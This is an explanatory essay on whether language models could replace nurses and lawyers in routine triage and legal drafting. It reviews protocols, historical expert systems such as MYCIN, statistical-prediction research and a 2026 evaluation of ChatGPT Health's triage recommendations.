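# Whether language models can replace professional judgment in routine medical triage and standard legal drafting

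## The claim and the terms it uses

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where to send them. Nurses do it when patients arrive at an emergency department and over the telephone. Standard drafting means writing common types of legal documents, such as debt claims or confidentiality agreements, from known facts. Both kinds of work are repetitive. A trained professional has usually looked at each case, but some people now propose using language models instead.

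The Tony Blair Institute's *Preparing the NHS for the AI Era*, a policy paper on Britain's National Health Service (NHS), describes "simple pathways" in which people diagnose, refer, treat and discharge themselves without meeting a clinician. The institute estimates that using AI across the services that direct patients to care could free 29 million general-practice appointments a year. Raj Panasar makes a similar argument about law in Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA*. His software-only law firm, LawFairy, has a licence from the English solicitors' regulator (the SRA). He says large areas of law consist of statutory tests, thresholds and eligibility criteria, which must be applied consistently and require no discretion.

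In its strongest form the claim has four premises:

1. A few hundred situations make up nearly all of the routine work.
2. For those situations, written rules and a large stock of solved examples settle the right action, so a machine that applies them will do what a competent professional would have done.
3. The machine can tell when a case falls outside them, and can pass that case to a human.
4. The fair comparison is with the nurse or lawyer whom people can actually get, at the hour and price on offer.

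The first premise has some support. Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content's *Office-Hours Telehealth Triage Protocols User's Guide* (2025), written for American telephone nurses, reports that its protocols cover over 95% of medical calls. This is the publisher's own figure, and it means that a protocol exists for the caller's problem. The second premise concerns whether the protocol would give the right answer without a nurse. The third is easy to overlook, but the safety of a system that handles 95% of calls well depends on how reliably it spots the other 5%.

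### A triage call

Suppose a father telephones a doctor's office about a five-year-old with a fever and a cough. The nurse takes the child's name and age, asks an open question about the main symptom, and then asks briefly about chronic illness, medicines and recent hospital stays. The nurse is gathering facts, which is harder than it sounds because the nurse cannot see the child and callers often describe physical signs inaccurately. So the nurse asks whether the child looks blue or the skin pulls in around the ribs, listens to the breathing over the phone, and may have the father count breaths. Deciding how bad the breathing is takes judgment, though the protocols supply a scale on which a child who speaks in phrases has moderate difficulty and one who manages only single words has severe difficulty.

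Next the nurse chooses a protocol from a library of 262 for children and 264 for adults. Typing "cough" into the search box is lookup. Choosing from the results requires judgment, guided by some rules of thumb, mainly to follow the most serious symptom. Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content warns that choosing the wrong protocol can cause serious triage errors.

From here the call is close to mechanical. The questions run from most urgent to least, and the first "yes" determines the disposition, the triage term for where the patient should go and how soon, which ranges from an ambulance to care at home. The nurse may choose a more urgent disposition, for example because the child has a complicated history or lives far from a hospital. A patient who sounds very sick or weak should come in even if the answer to every other question is "no". The publisher discourages choosing a less urgent disposition.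 The procedure therefore leaves room for judgment that nobody has written down, mostly to make the response more urgent.

The nurse then gives two or three pieces of advice, has the father repeat them in his own words, and explains when to call back. The supervising doctor is responsible for all the medical advice, whoever gives it.

### An unpaid invoice

Suppose one English company has done £1,000 of work for another and has not been paid. If the two never agreed a payment date, the payment becomes late 30 days after the customer gets the invoice or the supplier delivers the work, whichever is later, according to CW Growth Hub's *Late commercial payments*, a copy of government guidance. The supplier may then add interest at 8% plus the Bank of England base rate. The government's own *Late commercial payments* gives an example with a base rate of 0.5%, where interest on £1,000 is £85 a year,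 or £11.50 after 50 days. The supplier may also charge a fixed £70 for recovering a debt of this size.

All of that is lookup, but the statutory rate does not apply if the contract sets a different one, so somebody has to read the contract. Usually this means finding a clause. Sometimes it takes judgment, for instance when the only mention of interest is in small print that the customer sent after the work began.

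Before going to court, the supplier sends a letter of claim that sets out the basis of the debt and how the sum was calculated. *Pre-action conduct in the English courts*, by the law firm Ashurst, explains that the debtor should generally have 14 days to answer in a straightforward case and up to three months in a very complex one. Deciding which kind of case it is again requires judgment. Shelter's *Money claims process under part 7 Civil Procedure Rules* explains that a separate protocol for debt claims would apply if the debtor were an individual, which can be settled by checking the debtor's status and looking up the rule.

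The claim is a series of screens, which the government guidance *Issue an online money claim as a legal professional* describes one by one. The lawyer enters the parties, a short summary of the reason for the claim, a timeline, the evidence and the amount. The system calculates the interest and shows the court fee. Nearly all of this is fact-gathering and arithmetic, but the standard rate on the interest screen is 8%, and a claimant entitled to a different rate has to know that, enter it and explain why. No screen covers whether the customer had a fair complaint about the work or whether suing is worth the trouble.

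Rules set some of the limits on what counts as routine. *Make a court claim for money*, the guidance for the general public, states that nobody can claim online against a government department or for an unknown amount, and that nobody can claim at all against a person under the "Breathing Space" scheme, which gives debtors temporary protection. It also advises that a complex claim may need a lawyer, but leaves claimants to decide whether their claim is complex.

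The last step is signing the statement of truth. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 22*, the signer declares that they believe the facts are true and acknowledges that a false statement made without honest belief can lead to proceedings for contempt of court. A director or another senior person signs for a company. A lawyer may sign instead, but the court then treats the signature as the lawyer's own assurance that the client authorised it and understood the consequences. The signer must be an individual with a printed name, so a program cannot take this responsibility.

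After the claimant pays the fee, the system generates the claim form. If the defendant never replies, the claimant can request a judgment. If the defendant disputes the debt, the routine path ends, and mediation or a hearing may follow.

Most of the steps in both examples involve looking things up or gathering facts, which favours the claim. The remaining judgment takes only a few minutes, and much of it is deciding whether the case is as ordinary as it looks.

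### Written procedures already in use

The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) reports that 94% of emergency departments in the United States use the Emergency Severity Index, which sorts patients into five levels through four decision points. At the first, a patient who needs an immediate lifesaving intervention goes to level 1. At the second, a patient who is in a high-risk situation, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress goes to level 2. At the third, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resource, such as blood tests or scans, each remaining patient will need. Patients who need none go to level 5, those who need one go to level 4, and those who need more go to level 3. At the fourth, the nurse checks the vital signs and may move the patient to a more urgent level.

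The Emergency Severity Index looks like a decision path, a fixed sequence of questions and branches that ends in an action, but answering "is this a high-risk situation?" takes more judgment than answering "is the patient over 65?". The Emergency Nurses Association calls the result a "summative clinical judgment" and intends the index for nurses with experience of both emergency care and triage.

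NHS Pathways' *How it works* describes English telephone triage, in which call handlers without clinical training ask a set series of questions, beginning with consciousness and breathing, until they reach a disposition or hand the call to a clinician. In *NHS pathways national clinical governance group*, the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) reports a volume of over 15 million calls a year. The NHS also runs the same algorithm online, where patients aged five and over, or someone acting for them, answer the questions without a call handler.

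Lawyers usually start an ordinary contract from a form that an earlier lawyer wrote. They fill in the parties, dates and sums, and strike out the clauses that do not fit. Document-assembly software turns the form into a questionnaire and builds the document from the answers, much as the court's screens build a claim form.

Written procedures alone are therefore weaker evidence for the claim than they may seem. The nurses' protocols and the severity index rely on the reader to fill in what they leave out. The online version of the NHS algorithm is a much closer precedent because it cannot rely on its reader to do this.

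### How the software reaches an answer

An expert system, such as LawFairy, applies rules that people wrote from experts' knowledge or from law. Given a business debt of £1,000 and no contractual interest rate, such a system finds the rule for statutory interest and calculates the interest. The same facts always produce the same answer, and anyone can trace which rule produced it. If no rule fits the case, or the user enters a wrong fact, the system has no other knowledge to draw on.

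During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers in a language model until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Further training shapes it to give useful replies. The model then builds its answer piece by piece from what is likely to follow the user's message. Developers don't have to anticipate each case, and the model can work with a rambling description of a cough. However, the same question may get different answers, and the model may hallucinate, meaning that it presents invented content as fact.

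A model can be given solved examples in training or in the prompt. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, put them in the prompt, using messages that patients had sent to an online doctor service. They gave six models written definitions of four labels, from self-care to emergency referral, with zero, four or twelve examples. Even a large set of solved examples is only as reliable as whoever solved them. To get correct answers for scoring, Zhou and Li had another model propose labels for 300 test messages, and two researchers who checked the labels changed 114 of them.

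A hybrid system uses fixed rules to control the steps and a language model to read or write the text. When the father types that his daughter's "chest sucks in when she breathes", the model records a "yes" to the question about the skin around the ribs, and a rule then sets the urgency. For the invoice, a model might find the interest clause while ordinary code does the arithmetic. People can still inspect the rules, but the rules act on the model's reading of the text and don't correct it if it is wrong.

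### Substitution and assistance

Use of a system is assistance if a professional judges the individual case before the system's output takes effect, and substitution if no professional does. A nurse using a protocol is an example of assistance. When a call handler follows NHS Pathways to its end with no clinician involved, that is substitution even though a person handles the call, because no professional judges the case. The same is true when a patient uses the online version, or when a small business files its own claim through the court's service for people without a solicitor, which takes claims of up to £25,000.

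Escalation, which means handing a case from the system to a human professional, connects the two. NHS Pathways includes escalation in its design. A call handler who cannot identify a main symptom should seek clinical advice, and one section of the system is open only to clinicians, who can check earlier assessments or take over calls that have become too complex.

Zhou and Li conclude that models can help to set priorities and pick out messages for human review, but should not run on their own. They tested small models, though, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

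### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Under-triage means sending a patient to less urgent care than they need, which can be fatal. Over-triage means sending a patient to more urgent care than they need, which costs money and takes up other patients' time.

If 30 of 1,000 callers have an emergency, a system that sends nobody to hospital is right about 970 of them, or 97%, but misses every emergency. A system that sends all 30 to hospital, along with 100 people who did not need to go, is right about 90%. Choosing between them requires deciding how many needless referrals are as bad as one missed emergency. If that number is *k*, the first system's errors weigh 30*k* and the second's weigh 100, so the second is better when *k* is above about 3.3, even though it is less accurate. The American College of Surgeons applies similar reasoning to trauma patients. It suggests accepting about 5%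 under-triage and 25–35% over-triage, according to *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*.

Real figures show the same effect. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, compared the levels that nurses assigned in 5.3 million emergency visits in California with the care that the patients went on to receive. The nurses were right in 67.8% of visits, too cautious in 28.9% and not cautious enough in only 3.3%. Yet of the patients who turned out to need critical treatment, just 65.9% had been in the top two levels. The very sickest, who needed a lifesaving intervention within an hour of arrival, made up roughly one visit in 190. Misjudging every one of them would cost a triage system about half a percentage point of accuracy. (The yardstick is a hard one, since it assumes that a nurse at the door could have known everything that came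 later.)

Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses' accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, gave 30 written cases to 69 Swiss triage nurses, who got 59.6% right. That is fairly close to the Californian figure, but the Swiss nurses under-triaged more often than they over-triaged (26.8% against 13.6%), while the Californian nurses did the reverse. The mix of cases probably explains part of this difference. Twelve of the 30 cases belonged in the two most urgent levels, whereas the Californian nurses gave those levels to about 18% of visits. Having more urgent cases makes under-triage more likely, because a level 1 case cannot be over-triaged. Error rates from a set of test cases therefore need some adjustment for the mix of patients before they are applied to a real waiting room.

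### What each kind of evidence can answer

Much of the evidence on triage software comes from vignettes, which are short written test cases with an agreed right answer. Vignettes can show whether a system reaches that answer once somebody else has gathered the facts, but not whether it can get those facts from a caller. In similar tests of legal drafting, graders mark a document against a list of criteria. They can report the share of individual criteria met or the share of tasks in which every criterion is met, which is usually much lower.

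Trials with patients and clinicians test whether people who use the system do better than people who do not. Records of systems already in use show what happens with real cases, rather than cases written for a test, and cover more of them than any trial could, but often there is nothing to compare the results against. Assistance is safer than substitution only if the professional notices the system's mistakes. Studies of human reviewers therefore test whether they do, or whether automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, causes them to miss the mistakes.

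## Arguments about whether routine judgment can be written down or learned from examples

The claim's second premise, that written rules and solved examples determine the right action in routine cases, is much older than language models. Researchers tested a version of it in the 1930s by comparing experts' forecasts with those of simple formulas. From the 1970s, programmers tried to write down experts' knowledge, while philosophers argued that some of it could not be written down.

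### Formulas against experts

There are two ways to predict whether a student will pass or a prisoner will reoffend. Grove and Meehl describe a formal method, which uses an equation, a graph or an actuarial table, and an informal one, in which a person reaches a conclusion "in the head". In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl gathered the studies that had compared the two, which numbered 16 to 20 depending on how strictly they are selected. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better, according to the extracts in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

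The experts often had more information. At the University of Minnesota, a clerk predicted the first-quarter grades of 162 freshmen by putting their school rank and an aptitude score into an equation. The university's counsellors, most of whom had doctorates, did no better than the clerk, although they saw the same two numbers along with more test results, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interviewer's notes, and also met each student.

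In another study, Burgess looked back at 1,000 parole cases in Illinois and counted how many of 21 facts, such as type of crime and length of sentence, favoured each prisoner. Predictions of failure made this way were right 69% of the time, against 30% and 51% for two prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting success (85% and 80% against 76%), though they could set doubtful cases aside.

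Meehl warned that nearly all of these studies predicted success in training, reoffending, or recovery from a major psychosis. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a broader analysis of 136 studies from many fields. By Meehl's summary, the clinician did better in no more than 5% of them. The formulas' average lead was only about 10%, and many comparisons were close to a draw. But a draw is nearly as good as a win for someone who wants to replace the professional, because a formula costs almost nothing to apply.

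The formulas can be crude. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, examined linear models, which multiply each fact by a weight and add up the results. Statisticians normally use regression to find the weights that best fit past cases. Dawes also tried giving every fact the same weight, and choosing the weights at random, as long as each fact moved the prediction in the right direction. The table shows how closely each method's predictions tracked what happened, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

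| What they predicted | Human judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

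(The 0.19 belongs to a university admissions committee, and Dawes could calculate it for only 23 students.)

The "model of the judges" column matters most for systems that learn from examples. Researchers fitted a linear model to the judges' own predictions, then used it in place of the judges. The model beat the judges in every row. The usual explanation is that a model applies a person's policy consistently, while context and irrelevant details sway the person. A system trained on nurses' decisions could therefore outperform the nurses. Yet random weights did about as well as the copied ones, so the copying had captured little of the judges' skill in weighing facts. Most of the benefit came from looking at the right facts and adding them up consistently.

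People still had to choose and record those facts. Dawes thinks that experts are good at this and bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw, and rated how severe the disease was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did. The telephone nurses' protocols already divide the work this way: the nurse judges the child's breathing, and the protocol determines what happens next. The psychologists' evidence supports mechanising the second step, but it has little bearing on whether the first can be mechanised.

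Critics also objected to judging predictions by correlation, which doesn't reflect how harmful different errors are. Dawes replied that most social choices involve picking the best from a set of candidates, so only their order matters. That is a reasonable answer for university admissions, but in telephone triage, whether one caller needs an ambulance doesn't depend on the other callers. A formula could beat nurses on both correlation and accuracy and still miss more emergencies.

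Forecasts about the professions go well beyond this evidence. Vinod Khosla, a technology investor, argued in *Do We Need Doctors or Algorithms?* (2012) that people would eventually not need the average doctor, and later suggested that software could take over about 80% of what doctors do. Richard Susskind, a British specialist in legal technology, told the Council of Europe in 1990 that AI could help with compiling documents, managing cases and offering advice. In *The Future of the Professions* (2015), he and the economist Daniel Susskind predicted that technology would gradually dismantle the traditional professions. They argue that professional work breaks down into tasks, and that a machine can do a task well without doing it the way a professional does. Their argument is more useful here than Khosla's 80%, which is a guess, because people can test it one task at a time.

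### MYCIN and its specialists

A team at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) explains how it worked. MYCIN began with 200 rules and had almost 500 by 1978. Under one rule, if an unidentified organism is rod-shaped, grows in air and is "gram-negative" in a standard staining test, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to a particular family of bacteria. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 to +1.

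Nobody had to draw a decision path through these rules, because the program linked them together during each consultation. It started from a single goal rule, which recommends treatment if the patient has an organism that requires it, and worked backwards:

1. To establish whether an organism requires treatment, the program looked for rules that end in that conclusion. One of them applies when the organism is associated with significant disease.
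2. To establish whether the organism is significant, it looked for rules about significance. One of these applies when the sample came from a part of the body that is normally sterile.
3. No rule could establish where the sample came from, so the program displayed a question for the doctor.
4. The doctor's answer settled the rule about sterile sites, which helped to settle the rule about treatment, and so on back to the goal.

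This procedure kept irrelevant questions off the screen, and the doctor could type "WHY" to see the reasoning behind any question. It also depended on the doctor to describe the patient in terms that the rules used. If the doctor answered "unknown", the program usually ignored the rule. Shortliffe worried that a doctor asked for a diagnosis might type "a meningeal inflammation that is probably of infectious origin", which a language model would easily understand but the program could not have recognised as meningitis. He therefore had the program ask whether the patient had meningitis, yes or no.

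In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested the program on ten difficult meningitis cases, which a physician who did not know its methods had picked from hospital records. Five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each prescribed treatment from written summaries, and the researchers ran MYCIN on the same summaries. Eight experts from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions and the treatment each patient had actually received, without knowing that one set came from a computer.

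The experts found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five specialists and 30% for the student. A majority of the eight experts approved MYCIN's prescriptions in seven of the ten cases, but approved no specialist's in more than five. MYCIN's prescriptions always covered the treatable causes of the infection. Three of the specialists and the patients' original doctors also managed this, though the original doctors often did so by prescribing more drugs than necessary.

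MYCIN scored only two ratings out of 80 higher than the best specialist, so the result is better evidence that the program equalled specialists than that it surpassed them. The experts also disagreed with one another so much that nobody scored near 100%. Still, these were hard cases, and the study is good evidence that written rules can match specialists in a narrow field once somebody has examined the patient and summarised the findings.

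### The British Nationality Act as a program

Law seems easier to put into rules, since Parliament has already written it down. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) turned about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into some 500 rules. A student did the translation in two months without expert legal help.

The act first provides that a person born in the United Kingdom after it came into force is a British citizen if, at the time of birth, a parent is a citizen or is settled in the country. The program expresses this as a rule with four conditions: the person was born in the United Kingdom, the birth was on a certain date, that date is not before the act came into force, and a parent qualified on that date. Further rules define when a parent qualifies. To establish whether someone called Peter is a citizen, the program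 works backwards, as MYCIN did. It displays questions about when and where Peter was born, who his father is and whether his father was a citizen, and it can print the rules behind its answer.

The difficulties came from parts of the act that look simple. A newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Programs of this type often treat anything they cannot prove as false. If nobody knows who the parents are, the program cannot prove that either one qualifies, so it treats both as unqualified and denies the baby citizenship, which is the opposite of the act's intended result. The programmers avoided this by having the program ask the user about the parents' status only after somebody had identified both parents.

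Other provisions use vague phrases such as "having sufficient knowledge of English". The program assumed that these conditions were met and gave a qualified answer, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. Where the act gives the Secretary of State discretion, the programmers wrote an extra rule that applies only if the Secretary of State decides that it should. In both cases someone outside the program still has to make the judgment.

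Sergot and colleagues tried the program on only a limited number of real and imaginary people, and the small computers they had at first could run only about 150 of the rules. They did not do a blinded comparison with lawyers. Their work shows that rules can express most of a statute, but not whether an ordinary applicant would answer the questions correctly.

### Why such systems saw little routine use

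MYCIN's developers acknowledge in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that hospitals never used it in routine care. Sergot and colleagues never intended to turn their program into a full working system, so its absence from government offices proves little. But Leith, in *The rise and fall of the legal expert system*, considers the legal expert systems of that period a failure overall, and thinks the idea of packaging legal expertise still attracts "the unwary".

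Getting the rules out of experts was slow, and experts often cannot explain how they reach a decision. Leith opens with an enthusiast's description of the process as "intellectual cloning", in which programmers question experts until they know what the experts know. Sergot and colleagues mostly avoided these problems because their rules were already in print, which is one reason to expect law to suit this kind of program better than medicine.

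The rules also needed constant maintenance. Yu and colleagues partly credit MYCIN's performance to frequent updates from recent journals, which somebody would have had to keep paying for. In the nationality program, even a small change could be hard once there were hundreds of rules. For example, the act allows a child to become legitimate when the parents marry later, so whether a man counts as a child's father can depend on the date. To handle this, the programmers had to revise every rule that mentioned a parent.

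Using the systems also took time. A doctor had to type in answers to MYCIN's questions, including facts already in the patient's notes. Nobody had settled who would be responsible if a doctor followed bad advice. Yu and colleagues list cost and legal implications among the questions they left open.

Language models ease some of these problems much more than others. They can learn from examples without anyone interviewing an expert, and they can read the notes. Maintenance is still a problem. If Parliament changed the 8% used to calculate interest on late payments, a programmer could update a rule-based system by editing one number, but a language model's training data would still contain thousands of old letters of claim using 8%. Liability is no easier to settle when nobody can trace the answer to a rule. Traceable answers are part of the appeal of LawFairy, which the Law Gazette describes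 as an apparent return to expert systems.

### Knowledge that experts cannot put into words

Michael Polanyi, the chemist turned philosopher, argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a friend's face among thousands but cannot explain how. An experienced nurse may similarly hear that a child is seriously ill without being able to say which feature of the child's breathing indicates it. If so, interviewing nurses will not turn that knowledge into a written rule.

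The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a related argument against the AI research of his time in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He thought that people see what matters in a situation because they have bodies, needs and long experience of the world. A program with explicit rules, he argued, would need more rules to determine which rules were relevant, and further rules for applying those. *Mind over Machine* (1986), written with his brother Stuart, described beginners as following rules and experts as responding directly to situations they recognise. On this view, experts who are asked for their rules have to go back to thinking like beginners.

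These are strong arguments against expert systems, but much weaker ones against systems that learn from examples. Nobody has to state how to recognise a face to train a computer to do it. Dreyfus's account of expertise as recognition without rules is a fair description of how such systems work. The psychologists' results also count against part of his account. The doctors who examined the biopsies may well have responded directly to what they saw, but their overall impressions did not predict survival.

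Polanyi's argument still holds in one respect, because a model can learn tacit skill only from examples that preserve what the expert was responding to. Suppose a nurse hears something worrying in a child's breathing, sends the child to hospital, and writes "cough, fever, sounds unwell". A model trained on the notes can learn that "sounds unwell" goes with being sent to hospital, but it cannot learn to detect the sound. When a parent types to the model directly, it has neither the sound nor the nurse's phrase. Training on recordings would help with telephone calls.

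### Open texture

H. L. A. Hart, an English legal philosopher, argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that legal rules have an "open texture". His best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but its wording leaves unclear whether it covers a bicycle or a toy car. Adding more rules would not remove the problem, because their wording would also be unclear in some cases. In such cases somebody has to decide what the rule should mean, considering its purpose.

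The nationality program illustrates Hart's point, since its vague conditions stay undecided until somebody judges whether they are met. A model trained on past decisions can go further if courts have considered a phrase hundreds of times, because it may predict quite well how they would apply it next. But a prediction does not decide the case, and if courts have never considered the question or have disagreed about it, neither the examples nor the wording settles it.

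This objection is a better argument against software judges than against drafting software, because a judge has authority to settle what a rule means, while a lawyer who advises a client or drafts a claim only predicts what a judge would do. It also applies to few ordinary debt claims, where the amount is clear and the invoice is overdue. In contracts, part of the lawyer's skill is noticing that a word like "vehicle" could cause trouble and defining it before anyone signs. A model can do this too if it detects the problem, and drafting tests can measure whether it does.

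### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known argument for letting people overrule a formula. In his example, an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. You would ignore the equation. Broken legs are too rare for a statistician to have included them, and countless other rare events would change the prediction just as much.

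In the call about the cough, the father might mention that it started suddenly while his daughter was eating peanuts. She may have inhaled one. A fixed questionnaire with no question about choking has nowhere to record this. A language model can take account of it, because it can process whatever the father writes and was trained on many texts about inhaled peanuts. This is the clearest advantage that language models have over earlier systems. But the advantage disappears if the father doesn't think the peanuts are worth mentioning and the model's questions don't prompt him to, and only trials with real people can show how often that happens.

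Allowing exceptions also leads to errors, because people see exceptions where there are none. In another of the studies that Meehl collected, 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students, and 11 of the counsellors were less accurate than a simple equation. When counsellors knew the equation's prediction and were free to depart from it, they tended to do worse than the equation alone, though the difference was of borderline significance. Dawes describes a hospital that stopped using a diagnostic formula because it made obvious errors, although no clinician was known to be more accurate. A language model that departs from the standard answer whenever it finds an unusual detail could make the same mistake as the counsellors.

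### Rare cases

Even when all the relevant facts are available, there may be too many cases to prepare for. Suppose a triage system records 20 findings, each either present or absent. They can combine in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways, too many for anyone to write a separate rule for each.

A triage protocol does not need a separate rule for each of the roughly one million possible combinations of answers to 20 yes-or-no questions. In the telephone nurses' protocols, the first "yes" determines what care the nurse recommends, so a list of 20 questions has only 21 possible endings. A "yes" to the first question covers half the combinations. That is safe if the question is whether a child is struggling to breathe, because no other finding would make the case less urgent. It is less safe when two findings are dangerous only in combination. Most people with a fever can stay at home, and so can most people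 who had chemotherapy last week, but a fever soon after chemotherapy may mean a life-threatening infection. Twenty findings make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, which a committee of doctors could review one by one, so writing the rules is easier than the figure of a million suggests. Findings missing from the list are a greater danger than overlooked combinations.

Examples have a different weakness. Imagine a collection of 100,000 past contacts, each with the correct disposition. A presentation (a particular pattern of symptoms and history) that occurs once in 20,000 contacts should appear in it about five times. One that occurs once in 200,000 should appear half a time on average, and the probability that it does not appear at all is

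(1 − 1/200,000)^100,000 ≈ e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61, or 61%.

A presentation that rare would still come up about 75 times a year in a service like England's, which takes 15 million calls annually. There are also many kinds of rare presentation. If there were 1,000 kinds, each occurring once in 200,000 contacts, the collection would lack about 607 of them, which together would account for 0.3% of future contacts, or some 45,000 calls a year.

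The developers would not know which presentations were missing, but they could estimate how often new ones would turn up. I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. It divides the number of kinds of case that appear exactly once in the collection by the total number of examples. In this illustration, about 303 of the rare kinds would appear once among the 100,000 examples, which again gives 0.3%. The method requires people to agree on what counts as the same kind of case, which is a matter of medical judgment.

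Models can generalise from their training examples to new cases, so a missing example is not always a problem. A model trained on cases of fever after chemotherapy in adults may respond correctly when the patient is a child. Language models are also trained on textbooks and case reports, so they may recognise a disease that appears nowhere in the 100,000 contacts. Nurses rely on generalisation too, since one who took 10,000 calls a year would see a one-in-200,000 presentation about once in 20 years.

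Generalising from examples works best when similar cases need similar care, but some of the most dangerous cases look almost the same as common, harmless ones. Early meningitis can look like flu, and in a large collection of examples nearly everyone with those symptoms will have recovered at home. The examples therefore favour the wrong answer for a patient with meningitis, and adding more of the same kind would strengthen the error. A written rule can do better if doctors already know about the danger, because they can tell the system to ask about a stiff neck or a rash that does not fade under pressure, even if no such patient appears in the collection. But neither method can separate two patients whose recorded facts are identical.

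Checking whether a model has generalised correctly is also hard. Suppose the developers set aside all five examples of a one-in-20,000 presentation as a test, and the model gets every one right. Its true error rate could still be as high as 45%, since a model that fails 45% of the time would pass all five tests about once in 20 attempts (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). To bring that upper limit down to 5%, the developers would need 59 correct answers out of 59, and they would have to search well over a million contacts to find that many cases. Having doctors write the test cases would be cheaper.

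## Tests on written medical cases

Doctors who write vignettes can include dangers that rarely appear in records of past patient contacts. Researchers can also give a model the same case repeatedly while changing one detail, such as the patient's sex. The most disputed test of this kind appeared in February 2026.

### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. It gives health guidance directly to the public, including advice on how soon to see a clinician, so using it for triage means substituting it for professional judgment.

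In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began testing the service two days after its launch. They wrote two versions of 30 clinical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They made 16 variants of each version, for a total of 960 prompts, by changing the patient's race and sex and by including or leaving out two remarks. In one remark, family or friends played down the symptoms, and the other mentioned an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of insurance.

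Three physicians decided how urgent each case was on a four-level scale. They settled on a single level for half of the cases and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the other half. Even carefully written cases therefore often had no single right answer, which counts somewhat against the claim's second premise. The table covers only the cases with a single accepted level.

| Correct advice | Vignettes | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
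|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The last row attracted the most attention. In 33 of the 64 answers about emergencies, ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. The first row also matters, because the Tony Blair Institute's argument is about freeing appointments. ChatGPT Health told most patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, usually at a scheduled visit. This happened in 95.3% of answers when the prompt gave only symptoms and history, as most people at home would.

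Reassurance from family or friends had a limited effect. In the vignettes with two acceptable levels, ChatGPT Health's recommendation differed from its baseline in 13.3% of answers with the reassurance and 3.3% without it. The physicians still considered nearly all of the changed recommendations acceptable. Among urgent and emergency cases with a single right answer, reassurance made no significant difference to the rate of under-triage, which was 13.4% with it and 17.9% without it.

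An irrelevant detail had a larger effect in one case of suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a link to a crisis line. The banner appeared in all 16 answers to a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none of the 16 when the prompt also included normal laboratory results, which do not make suicide less likely. The banner appeared for only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, which consisted of seven scenarios in two versions each. A simple rule to show the banner whenever a prompt mentioned suicide would have been more consistent.

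### Two scenarios behind 64 emergencies

The 64 answers about emergencies came from four vignettes based on only two scenarios. In one, a 36-year-old's asthma attack had lasted 12 hours despite four uses of an inhaler. In the other, a 23-year-old had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. According to the study's supplement, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and the ketoacidosis in five of 32, all five in the version with laboratory results.

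In the asthma case, the tool mentioned the warning sign, a slightly raised level of carbon dioxide in the blood, but then gave reasons not to worry. For example, it noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences. Telephone nurses also use speech to judge breathing, so the tool had some reason to consider it. But the patient's condition was getting worse, and the tool assessed it as though it would stay the same. In the ketoacidosis case, the tool sometimes identified the illness correctly but still advised waiting.

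In the published peer reviews, one reviewer objected to basing the main finding on so few emergencies. In response, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. The reviewer concluded that the tool seemed to do better with emergencies than the original draft had suggested. The reviewer also pointed out that changing race, sex and the other details had little effect on the answers, so the researchers had not really run 960 separate tests.

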